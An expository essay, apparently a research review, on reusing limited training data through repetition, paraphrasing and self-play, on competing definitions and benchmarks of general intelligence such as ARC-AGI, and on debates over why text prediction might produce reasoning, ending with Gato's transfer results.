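Kim and colleagues repeated their comparison on corpora of up to 1.6 billion tokens and found similar savings at every size. They therefore predict that the fivefold saving will persist on larger corpora. But GPT-3 was trained on nearly 190 times as much text as their largest corpus, and other fits suggest that reuse becomes less valuable as a corpus grows.

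### Where the laws disagree

Lovelace and colleagues measured how their penalty for repetition grows after the first pass. In its simplest form, they add this to the Chinchilla formula:

P × R × N/U

R is again the number of repeats, N the number of parameters and U the number of distinct tokens. With the usual weight decay, the fitted value of P was 0.023. The rest of the formula counts repeated tokens as fresh, so each extra pass lowers the predicted loss through one term and raises it through another, and the loss can eventually rise overall. A version with four constants fits better, and in that version the damage from repetition grows faster than the number of repeats. It estimates that repetition over eight epochs adds 0.135 nats to the loss for a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million tokens.

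According to this law, a developer with plenty of computing power should train a larger model for fewer epochs, the opposite of Muennighoff and colleagues' advice. Lovelace and colleagues used each law to choose a model size and number of epochs for a dataset of 500 million tokens and the same computing budget, then trained the resulting models. The model chosen with the unmodified Chinchilla law had 700 million parameters and reached a loss of 3.02 after 10 epochs. The one chosen with Muennighoff and colleagues' law had 950 million parameters and reached 2.96 after 7 epochs. The one chosen with the new law had 2.2 billion parameters and reached 2.88 after only 3 epochs.

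They also found out why the advice differed. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken the constants of the underlying Chinchilla law from another team's runs. Those constants explained only 71% of the variation in Muennighoff and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, which repeat no data, while constants fitted to those runs explained 99%. With the fitted constants, the constant for excess parameters rises from 5.31 to 3,294, which is effectively no discount, and their law also favours larger models. The ceiling of 95 billion effective parameters therefore came mostly from using the wrong baseline. This is good evidence because it comes from the original team's own data.

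The newer law is also unreliable far from the data it was fitted to. Lovelace and colleagues fitted it to models with at most a billion parameters. In its simplest form, with its own constants, it implies that a second pass over GPT-3's corpus would lower the original model's loss by 0.016 nats but add a penalty of 0.013, so it would barely help. For the model a thousand times larger, the penalty would be 13 nats, which can't be right because even an untrained network's loss is only 10.8.

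They also fitted each weight decay setting separately. Strong weight decay cut P by about 70% but slightly raised the loss on fresh text. This helps explain why Kim and colleagues, who raised the weight decay as their models grew, saw no upturn.

Xu and colleagues, like Videau and colleagues, object to the separate terms for size and data. With separate terms, halving the text would raise a tiny model's loss by exactly as much as a huge one's. Xu and colleagues trained five sizes of model on four sizes of corpus and found that having less text raised the loss more in larger models, so a corpus that can't grow limits a large model more than a small one. This makes sense, since a small model can't absorb the extra text anyway. Their law, SoftQ, also raises the sum of the two terms to a power. After fitting it to the three smaller corpora, they predicted the losses on the largest with a typical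 error of 0.006 nats, against 0.031 for the Chinchilla form.

Estimates differ most on the limit to how much repetition can add. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, used the same exponential curve as Muennighoff and colleagues but let R*, which sets this limit, vary with model size and corpus size. In their fit, model size has almost no net effect on R* when the corpus is fixed, and R* is roughly proportional to corpus size to the power −0.42. Endless repetition would then add about 22 times the original text for a corpus of 200 million tokens, but only about 1.1 times for GPT-3's 300 billion.

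| Passes over GPT-3's 300 billion tokens | Tokens processed | Worth in fresh tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues | Worth in fresh tokens, Qin and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.6 trillion | 0.59 trillion | 0.50 trillion |
| 4 | 1.2 trillion | 1.12 trillion | 0.61 trillion |
| 16 | 4.8 trillion | 3.18 trillion | 0.63 trillion |
| 31.6 | 9.5 trillion | 4.29 trillion | 0.63 trillion |
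| No limit | No limit | 4.92 trillion | 0.63 trillion |

Qin and colleagues' column extrapolates from models with at most 600 million parameters, and their exponents are very uncertain. It may also be too pessimistic. For the model with 8.7 billion parameters that made four passes over 44 billion tokens, their law predicts a loss about 2% higher than with fresh text, but the measured difference was 0.5%. But a constant R* predicted their own runs about 40% less accurately than a varying one. The true figure for a corpus like GPT-3's is probably between the two columns, and neither is close to 9.5 trillion.

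### Text that models and programs write

When repeating a corpus stops helping, a developer can try rewriting it to produce more text. Qin and colleagues had SmolLM2, a small language model from outside the experiment, rewrite each document up to 16 times in styles such as a table or a list of questions and answers. At 20 tokens per parameter, training on the rewrites worked better than repeating the originals for models below about 50 million parameters, but worse for models above about 190 million. By extrapolation, paraphrasing would stop helping at about 7 billion parameters and above. This seems inconsistent with earlier work, which Qin and colleagues cite, that found rewriting web documents made training about three times faster. The extrapolation needs to be tested on larger models.

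Paraphrasing also changes the question, because the corpus is no longer fixed. SmolLM2 learned from much other text, and some of what it learned can leak into its rewrites. In Kim and colleagues' distillation, by contrast, the teachers had seen only the same 200 million tokens. A useful test is whether someone with the original corpus, the software and a source of random numbers could recreate all the training data. Repetition, masking, ensembles and distillation from one's own models pass this test, but using an outside paraphraser or mixing in computer code does not. Muennighoff and colleagues found that mixing in code could double the effective amount of text.

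Text from simple programs passes the test too, and developers can generate unlimited amounts of it. In pre-pretraining, a model trains on such artificial sequences before it trains on language. One kind consists of nested brackets, where every opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket. Another records a grid of cells that changes step by step according to a hidden rule. Researchers hope the model learns to keep track of nested structure or to infer rules from context. Earlier studies reported gains, including a 5.7% reduction in perplexity (the exponential of the loss) for a model with 1.6 billion parameters.

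In *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced one of these results, a 5.4% improvement from an artificial training stage on the changing grids. When they shrank the random starting values that represent the tokens, the models with and without this stage both improved, but the one without it improved more, and the gap closed. With every method tuned, pre-pretraining still helped when it was extra computation on top of 50 or 100 million tokens of language, but the advantage was gone by a billion tokens.

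Spending part of a fixed computing budget on artificial data before language training never gave a lower held-out loss than spending all of it on language. Even with only 100 million tokens of real text, repeating that text worked better than adding any of the artificial sequences. Stern and colleagues also found that models forgot what they had learned from the artificial data once language training began. Mixing that data in throughout training prevented the forgetting but didn't significantly improve the loss on real text.

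In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) used no corpus. They started with two networks with random parameters. One, the generator, writes short programs in a minimal language that can express any computation. A computer runs the programs, and the other network, the learner, trains to predict their output. Reinforcement learning trains the generator to write programs that are useful to the learner. Cowsik and colleagues reward output that would push the learner's parameters further in the direction they have recently been moving, on the theory that lasting movement reflects structure the learner can build on. They decided against rewarding difficulty alone because random noise is as hard to predict as anything, yet the learner can learn nothing from it.

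Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on data that neither network had trained on, including English text, images, speech and music. Its loss fell predictably as the computing power for self-play grew, and it also became capable of in-context learning. A learner that trained on programs drawn at random from the same language improved much more slowly, so the generator contributed to the improvement. Natural data played one small part, because the researchers used web text and DNA sequences to choose settings such as the learning rate.

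Self-play can teach general regularities, such as copying and nesting, that appear in many kinds of data. It can't teach what Cowsik and colleagues call contingent information, such as English vocabulary or the date of a battle, because nothing in the programs depends on it. Self-play is also no longer offline training, because the generator improves with practice and what it writes next depends on what the learner has already learned. Its success therefore can't show whether a model could learn as much from pre-recorded data.

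## What must a system do to count as general?

However a developer reuses a corpus, the model stores what it learns in weights that are frozen after training. Whether such a model could be general depends partly on whether a general system has to keep learning. A system might know every profession as well as a good practitioner and be able to reason through an unfamiliar problem within one session, but retain nothing afterwards. A lawyer who explained a client's case to it on Monday would have to explain it all again on Tuesday. This system would do very well under some published definitions of general intelligence and fail under others.

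### Performance across all environments

The most abstract definition comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected experts' informal definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions. An environment responds to those actions with new observations and with rewards. The score for an agent π is

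Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simple ones more weight to reward agents for preferring simple explanations, as ordinary intelligence tests do. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k^4 − 20k^3 + 70k^2 − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers but gives 58 for the fifth, which would be marked wrong on a test. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments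 but rejects giving simple ones more weight. The weighting matters because an agent could do terribly in every environment that takes a long program to describe and lose almost none of its score, even if the real world is one of those environments.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low under the formula, since chess is a single, fairly complex environment. A crude program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and rewards would score higher. The formula places no limits on an agent's internal workings, so an agent can store what it learns in its weights, in a notebook or in the text of its input, and frozen weights don't in themselves lower its score.

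Forgetting is a disadvantage, though. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an environment gives a reward only when the agent does the opposite of what it did last time, which an agent with no memory can't exploit. The imagined system would manage this within a session, but it would lose rewards wherever success depends on something from an earlier session, and some of those environments are simple enough to have significant weight in the score. It would therefore score far above Deep Blue and somewhat below an identical system with a memory. The exact difference from that system can't be calculated, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn the definition into a practical test.

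*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades breadth and performance separately. Its performance levels run from roughly that of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to better than everyone. A system can reach any of these levels on one narrow task or on a wide range of non-physical tasks. The imagined system would reach a high level on most of that range, but it would do badly at learning new skills, which the paper includes among the tasks. The system's rating therefore depends on how many exceptions the grader allows.

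### Ten human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses the most familiar standard for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a well-educated adult. Its ten broad abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human cognition that psychologists built from about a century of test results. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a score of 100% means AGI.

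| Ability, out of 10% | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

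GPT-5 is several generations old, so these totals are weak evidence about current models. The zeros for storage are more interesting because they come from how developers deploy models, not from a lack of skill. To score on storage, a system has to, for example, remember the gist of a story later or keep applying a user's correction without a reminder.

The imagined system would score only 90% even if it earned full marks for the other nine abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues write that such a system would suffer from a form of "amnesia" that severely limits what it can do, and they recommend publishing the whole profile because the total score doesn't show this problem. They also acknowledge that weighting the abilities equally is a choice. Somebody who thinks memory matters more than auditory processing would score the system well below 90%.

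It's less clear whether the memory has to be in the weights. The storage tests measure only behaviour, so a frozen model with good enough external storage might pass them. But Hendrycks and colleagues call feeding a model ever longer inputs a "capability contortion", a workaround that makes a system look more general than it is. They argue that it is inefficient and fails on tasks that build on days or weeks of context. One remedy they suggest is a module that keeps adjusting the weights. Their definition doesn't strictly rule out frozen weights, but they clearly doubt that a frozen system would meet it.

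*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a different criticism, that this definition treats breadth as covering many domains and doesn't require a system to carry its abilities over to new conditions. Problems that are new to the system matter mainly in on-the-spot reasoning, which is a tenth of the score, so a model could get most of the way to 100% on familiar material.

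### LeCun's denial

Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer and Meta's former chief AI scientist, thinks that general intelligence doesn't exist. In a December 2025 interview, he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people handle the physical world and each other well but are poor at chess, and seem general to themselves only because they can't conceive of the problems they can't solve. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis wrote that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but that a brain could in principle learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

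LeCun answered that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary, and supported the claim about humans with a count. Suppose the optic nerve has a million fibres, each either on or off. A yes-or-no judgement about what the eye sees is then a function from a million bits to one, and there are 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. Describing every connection in a brain takes perhaps 3 × 10^15 bits, so brains can compute at most 2^(3 × 10^15) of these functions, a vanishingly small fraction.

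LeCun's count of possible functions is right, but it gives every function equal weight. Almost all of them have no pattern, so the shortest way to describe one is to list its answer for each of the 2^1,000,000 possible images. Legg and Hutter's weighting, which favors functions with short descriptions, would give them almost no weight. LeCun's argument shows that no brain or computer is universal, which Hassabis had already granted. It doesn't address the weaker kind of generality in dispute here, which is the ability to handle most of the intellectual tasks that people can.

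LeCun's alternative emphasizes learning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), which he wrote with three colleagues, proposes aiming for systems that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. The imagined system would also fall short of this goal because it never retains what it learns.

### Skill at acquiring skills

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill at almost any one task with enough data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much experience it needed. The imagined system gets no credit for its expertise under this definition. It can learn a skill during a session but loses it by the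 next day.

Chollet also designed a set of puzzles to measure this, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help. People need about 30 seconds per puzzle. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, machines improved slowly. The best entry in 2020 solved about 20% by brute-force search. In 2024 the top score on the private puzzles reached 53.5%, with a method that briefly trains the model further during the test.

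Language models that answer without first reasoning at length still did poorly on these puzzles in March 2026. This is some of the better evidence that predicting text doesn't by itself teach a model to handle unfamiliar tasks. But the puzzles are grids of colours and the models learned mostly from text, so some of the difficulty may come from the format.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules that take people about five minutes to work out. That year's winning entry scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this year's winner scored 91.25% and that three other teams passed 85%.

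Some of that improvement may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from transfer to new tasks. A developer can have a model generate millions of such puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the correct ones, until hardly any test puzzle is unfamiliar. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the number code that ARC puzzles use for colours, though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

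### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with short games that come with no explanation of the controls, rules or aim. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has discovered. The games use no words, numbers or cultural symbols, and most people can finish a game within about 20 minutes.

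*Schema* (2026) describes how the score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by people playing for the first time. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that takes 40 actions where the human baseline is 20 gets about a quarter of the credit for that level. Later levels count for more. There are 25 public games, and the Foundation keeps another 110 private for its own evaluations and for competitions.

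In March the best model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3. By July OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.78% on the semi-private games and 13.33% on the public ones. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, then raised the same model's score on the public games to 95.35% without changing its weights. They changed the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and carries out its actions. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a gain from simpler changes, which let the model keep its reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long sessions to fit in the input.

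The models have also improved. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The table gives the scores that ARC Prize and Faisal reported for two setups. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes, while the provider's adapter also preserves its earlier reasoning.

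| Model | Reported | Standard setup | With provider's adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | Not reported |

The gap between the two columns comes from memory during play, since the weights are the same in both. Smaller models can also do well this way. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, Frieder (2026) used an open model without internet access or any weight training on the test games. The agents kept files of the rules they had confirmed and those they had ruled out, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

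The ARC Prize Foundation considers ARC-AGI-3 beaten when a system matches human efficiency on games it has never seen. The best models now do, at least with an adapter. This isn't the same as meeting Chollet's definition, because the score doesn't account for anything a model read before the test. The Foundation also doesn't count reasoning steps as actions, so a model can reason for any length of time between moves. The games are short too, and the imagined system could get a perfect score because it would never need to remember one game while playing the next.

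### Are frozen skills enough?

The essay that criticises AlphaStar for its frozen weights emphasises learning even more than Chollet does. It argues that a large stock of frozen skills isn't general intelligence, because having a skill normally includes being able to adapt. A professional StarCraft player who meets a strategy that nobody has tried before may lose the first few games but then works out a response. On this view, the imagined system has no skills in the full sense except during a session.

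Unfreezing the weights wouldn't help much either, according to the essay, because current methods learn too slowly. AlphaStar played against itself for 60,000 years, which the essay counts as 2,500 times the experience of a human professional. That comparison generously credits the human with 23 years of play, equal to 16 hours a day from birth to the age of 35. Extra data can't always make up for slow learning. Almost no recordings of psychotherapy sessions exist, for example, and any recordings become outdated when conditions change. The essay put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 at well under one in a thousand.

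One of the essay's supporting arguments was that language models had never produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field. That argument has since failed. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics.

The best objection to the main argument is that it confuses how quickly a system learns during training with how quickly the finished system adapts to something new. Building AlphaStar from almost nothing took 60,000 years of experience, but the essay's conclusion is about adaptation, and slow training can produce a system that adapts fast. ARC-AGI-3 measures adaptation directly, and on most levels GPT-6 Astra needed less experience of the game than a typical person did. AlphaStar couldn't adapt like this, so it was a poor guide to what later systems with frozen weights could do.

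This answer covers only about the first 20 minutes. No ARC-AGI-3 game lasts nearly as long as the essay's month of matches, in which the human players keep learning while AlphaStar stays the same. A model that works out a game faster than a person may still fall behind someone who has been doing a job for a year and remembers all of it.

### How reliable does it have to be?

A system can also have broad abilities and use them erratically. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with one original and three variants that change the names or layout but keep the same logic.

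The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on each of four tries, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. It also widened small differences between models, as Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on whole groups.

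Some drop is expected even if errors are random. A model with 97.8% accuracy that made random mistakes would get all sixteen right only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra, which has that accuracy, got all sixteen right 92.4% of the time, because most of its errors fall on a few questions that it gets wrong every time. For the stronger models generally, failing one question is only weak evidence that the model will fail the variants, which suggests that these models usually have the ability but don't always apply it.

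About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. Another 8% or so are more relevant to what models learn from a corpus. In these cases, the model either accepted a false premise or gave the textbook answer to a well-known riddle even though the question had changed a crucial detail.

People aren't perfectly reliable either. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions right, fewer than the best models. The choice of questions affects both figures, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least three out of four people could answer and that some earlier model had got wrong. They gave each tester a question only once, so there is no human score for consistency. Without that comparison, the 85.8% is only weak evidence that a model isn't general, though it is a good reason to check the model's work.

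### Four requirements

The definitions and tests combine four requirements that a system can meet or fail separately.

- Breadth is competence at most of the kinds of intellectual work that people do. The ten abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues score are a measure of it. A system could have breadth because its training data covered nearly everything, and still be helpless with anything the data left out.
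- Transfer to unfamiliar tasks means solving problems unlike those in training. It doesn't require breadth. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored about 36% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard.
- Learning during use means improving through experience after training ends, and keeping the improvement for as long as the work requires. That might be 20 minutes for a game and years for a profession. The imagined system has breadth and transfer but can't learn anything that has to last beyond a session.
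- Finding what no one has shown means reaching correct results that no person or program had already produced. A system could learn quickly from good teachers and never manage this. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to test for it in ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas and not only the application of known ones.

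## Why would predicting a corpus produce general problem solving?

A model trained on most of the world's public text will naturally have breadth. Transfer to unfamiliar tasks is harder to explain, because training only adjusts the model to predict the next token of something a person has already written. In the best-known explanation, *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern Branwen argues that a model soon learns the easy patterns in text and can then improve only by modelling what the text is about. If the text is varied enough, one general method also takes up less of the network than many specialised ones.

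### From letter counts to arithmetic

Branwen measures progress in bits per character. An untrained model needs 8 bits to encode each character. Once it has learned that "e" is more common than "z" and that a space comes about every five characters, it needs about 5. Learning which words exist brings this down to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, its sentences start to make sense. The model learns these patterns first because they are simple and appear in almost every line.

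Later gains are smaller and harder to get, and Branwen concludes that the last ones require the deepest understanding. In a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream, correctly connecting "she" with a name several words back saves less than 0.02 bits per character. Remembering ten sentences later that a character has died saves less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. By this stage, most of the avoidable errors come from misunderstanding the subject, such as expecting ice cream to melt in a freezer, and knowing more about spelling or grammar won't fix them.

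Suppose a story contains this passage: "The bus left the depot with nineteen passengers. Six got off at the market and eleven got on. At the hospital half of them got off, which left". The next word is "twelve". A model that predicts only that a number comes next might spread its probability evenly over twenty number words, for a loss of 3.0 nats. A model that calculates how many passengers remain might give "twelve" a probability of 90%, for a loss of 0.1 nats.

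A network could also memorise the answer, and Branwen expects it to do so at first. In the space it would need for a general addition procedure, it could probably store tens of thousands of separate sums. But a web-sized corpus contains far more sums than that, and each one memorised takes up more space, while the procedure stays the same size. With enough examples, the procedure becomes the more compact way to lower the loss. Branwen thinks the same pressure produces in-context learning, because the corpus contains so many slightly different tasks that a network does better by learning a general way to pick them up. Similarly, in simple video games, agents trained on hundreds of levels get worse at other levels, but agents trained on thousands begin to handle levels they have never seen.

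The weak point is the assumption that training will find the general procedure. The 2022 post *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* argues that many different functions fit any dataset, and that neural networks mostly interpolate between examples. For example, a network that has seen points on part of a parabola won't work out that the curve continues as y = x². The post also describes an experiment with Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine how a grid of cells changes. After training on over a million examples, the smallest network that could represent the rules exactly still couldn't predict even two steps ahead. Networks with many spare copies of their parts did better, which fits Branwen's view that size makes good solutions easier to find. Small transformers have also learned some kinds of arithmetic, with their accuracy jumping to 100% during training.

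### How much would a lower loss be worth?

Branwen at first found the argument logically sound but unconvincing. The argument concerns the knowledge that perfect prediction would require, but a real model might need more text than exists, or might absorb facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Branwen's mind because it could do so much more than GPT-2. By Branwen's estimate, GPT-3 had cut GPT-2's loss from about 3.3 to 1.73, and a thousand times more computing power would cut it to 1.24.

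The first of those figures is in bits and the other two are in nats. GPT-2's loss was about 2.3 nats, so GPT-3 reduced it by a quarter rather than a half. Correcting this helps Branwen's case, because the projected drop to 1.24 is then slightly larger in proportion than the drop from GPT-2 to GPT-3 that had seemed so impressive.

The comparison with people is a bigger problem. Branwen puts human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, and argues that a model that predicted every string as well as a person would have to understand what the person understands. At roughly four characters per token, GPT-3's 1.73 nats per token is about 0.6 bits per character. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different texts, but GPT-3 seems to have been near the human average while still failing at things people find easy. It had memorized far more names, quotations and stock phrases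 than any reader, which could offset weak reasoning in its average score. A near-human average therefore doesn't show that a model predicts every string as well as a person, which the argument requires.

In *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021), nostalgebraist accepted that loss would keep falling, perhaps to the floor set by the randomness of text, and that a model at that floor would have a large share of human abilities. But the post questioned whether models would become noticeably smarter at any scale people could afford, because the abilities that matter might all depend on a final reduction in loss too small to distinguish from noise.

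If one token in 10,000 requires the kind of counting in the bus passage, a model that masters it lowers its average loss by only about 0.0003 nats. That sliver is about one seventieth of the difference Kaplan and colleagues found between otherwise identical runs with different random starting values. But training computes an adjustment to the parameters for each token before averaging them, and a token with a loss of 3 nats produces a large adjustment. A model can therefore learn a skill that hardly affects its average loss. The sliver argument is better evidence that average loss is a poor measure of reasoning than that training can't produce reasoning.

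Nostalgebraist also doubted that GPT-3 was clearly smarter than GPT-2, because a larger model may score higher on the tests either by being better at the task or by being better at guessing from the prompt which task the tester wants. A fairer method is to train each model briefly on the task, which teaches it to use whatever ability it has. After this training, BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most of the same tasks as GPT-3 did from examples in its prompt. Either GPT-3 was much more capable than its scores suggested, or the extra size had achieved very little.

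An ability that seems to appear suddenly as models get larger may have been improving gradually in smaller models. OpenAI researchers had reported that a model with 100 million parameters names George Washington as every American president, and that models need about 3 billion to get the order right. When nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 models a list of presidents to continue, the smaller ones often had the right name among their ten most likely guesses. But nostalgebraist later added that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of difficult tasks, showed sudden gains on some tasks at around 100 billion parameters.

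### A faulty task or a faulty learner?

In *Environments as a bottleneck in AGI development* (2020), Richard Ngo asked whether text prediction is the right kind of task. He contrasted the easy paths hypothesis, that many training tasks would lead a network to general intelligence, with the hard paths hypothesis, that such tasks are rare and most networks get stuck with narrow skills. A network could get stuck this way even on a task where a general intelligence would get the best possible score, because training follows whichever small change lowers the loss now.

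Ngo's main evidence was the history of AI. People had expected chess to require general intelligence, but machines mastered it with skills that were useful for nothing else, and then did the same with Go and StarCraft. Human evolution is weak evidence on the other side, because any creature able to ask the question must come from an environment that produced general intelligence, however rare such environments are.

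Steve Byrnes, the author of the 2020 post on transformers, replied that the task was fine. GPT-3 had picked up a wide range of human-like concepts from text, he thought, and what held it back was its architecture. To find out where they disagreed, Byrnes wrote a caricature of each view:

- On Byrnes's view, transformers can't reason. Somebody will eventually invent a learner that can, and it will become an AGI when trained on the same text as GPT-3.
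- On Ngo's view, reasoning is something a model learns if its task calls for it. If a transformer trained on text can't reason, text prediction probably doesn't require reasoning, and a better learner trained on the same text wouldn't reason either.

Ngo accepted the caricature. He thought GPT-3's success with language, arguably without reasoning, was the same type of evidence as Deep Blue's success at chess, though significantly weaker. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, largely agreed with Ngo but pointed out that nobody yet knew whether transformers trained on text could reason. He thought it possible but unlikely that text prediction would be enough with a slightly better learner. Both said GPT-3 had made them think the choice of task mattered less than they had believed.

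If developers kept the transformer but changed the training task, Ngo would expect a suitable task to produce reasoning, while Byrnes would expect the transformer to fail anyway. Developers have since run something close to this experiment by adding practice to training. Today's leading models are still mostly transformers, and they solve problems that nobody had solved before, so Byrnes was wrong to claim that no transformer of any size could reason.

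This doesn't prove that predicting text was a faulty task, because practice starts from a model that has already learned from text, and may mostly bring out abilities it already has. Byrnes was also partly right that reasoning requires a search for good explanations while the model is running. Current models do something like that when they write out long intermediate steps, trying approaches and dropping the ones that fail.

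### What Gato's tasks taught each other

If varied data favours general methods, learning one task should help with others. DeepMind's Gato is a good test because it was trained on 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images, chatting and stacking blocks with a robot arm. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) used a single transformer with 1.2 billion parameters for all of them. They converted words, image patches, button presses and joint movements into one sequence of tokens, and Gato learned to predict the text and actions in it, much as GPT-3 learned to predict words.

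About 85% of Gato's training mix was recordings of simulated games and robots. Most came from specialist programs that had learned their own tasks through practice, and Reed and colleagues kept the more successful attempts. Gato never practised the tasks itself. When tested, it received a recorded demonstration of the task as input and then chose its own actions. It reached more than half the specialist's score on over 450 of the 604 tasks, and matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on Atari matched or beat the average human on 44, so sharing the network with hundreds of other tasks seems to have reduced Gato's skill at Atari.

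Reed and colleagues measured transfer by training a smaller version of Gato, with 364 million parameters, on data that excluded four tasks. They then trained it further on a limited number of demonstrations of each task and compared it with networks that had first been trained on less data or none. Because the further training changed Gato's weights, the experiment doesn't show whether it could have adapted with its weights frozen.

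| New task | Earlier training on related tasks only | On text and images only | On everything |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swinging up and balancing a pole | Helped | Made no difference | Helped most |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm | Helped | Did harm | Helped most, by a small margin |
| Collecting apples in order in a 3D world | Helped, almost to the maximum score | Helped | No better than related tasks |
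| Boxing on Atari | Did harm | Did harm | Did harm |

Training on text and images helped only with the apple task, where the scenes look fairly natural. Reed and colleagues suggest that captioning photographs had taught the network something useful about such scenes. Boxing looks unlike the rest of the data, and a network that started from random values learned it better than any of the previously trained ones. In simulated block stacking, the version trained only on stacking did best overall.

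The most impressive transfer was on a real robot. Every stacking demonstration in Gato's original training put a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues then spent under three hours recording 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, and trained Gato on these and some simulated examples. It succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts. But the two tasks were very similar and used the same robot.

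Nostalgebraist concluded that Gato had compressed many narrow policies (learned ways of acting) into one network and done little else. On this view, Gato was like a storage drive full of specialist programs, with a script that picks which one to load, and anyone with a new task could train the closest specialist instead of Gato. Oliver Sourbut (2022) interpreted the results similarly in *Gato’s Generalisation*, guessing that Gato recognised each kind of task from the format of its input and then used behaviour it had learned mostly separately. Sourbut proposed checking whether the network's early layers identify the task.

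The charge is mostly fair, but "only" goes too far. Data from other domains helped with the pole task and, slightly, with the assembly task, which wouldn't have happened if Gato were just a collection of separate programs. Larger versions of Gato also needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to new block shapes. Four held-out tasks are too few to settle the matter. The results count against the idea that variety automatically produces general methods, but they are weak evidence about a much larger model trained mainly on text, because Gato was small and text made up only about 7% of its training mix.

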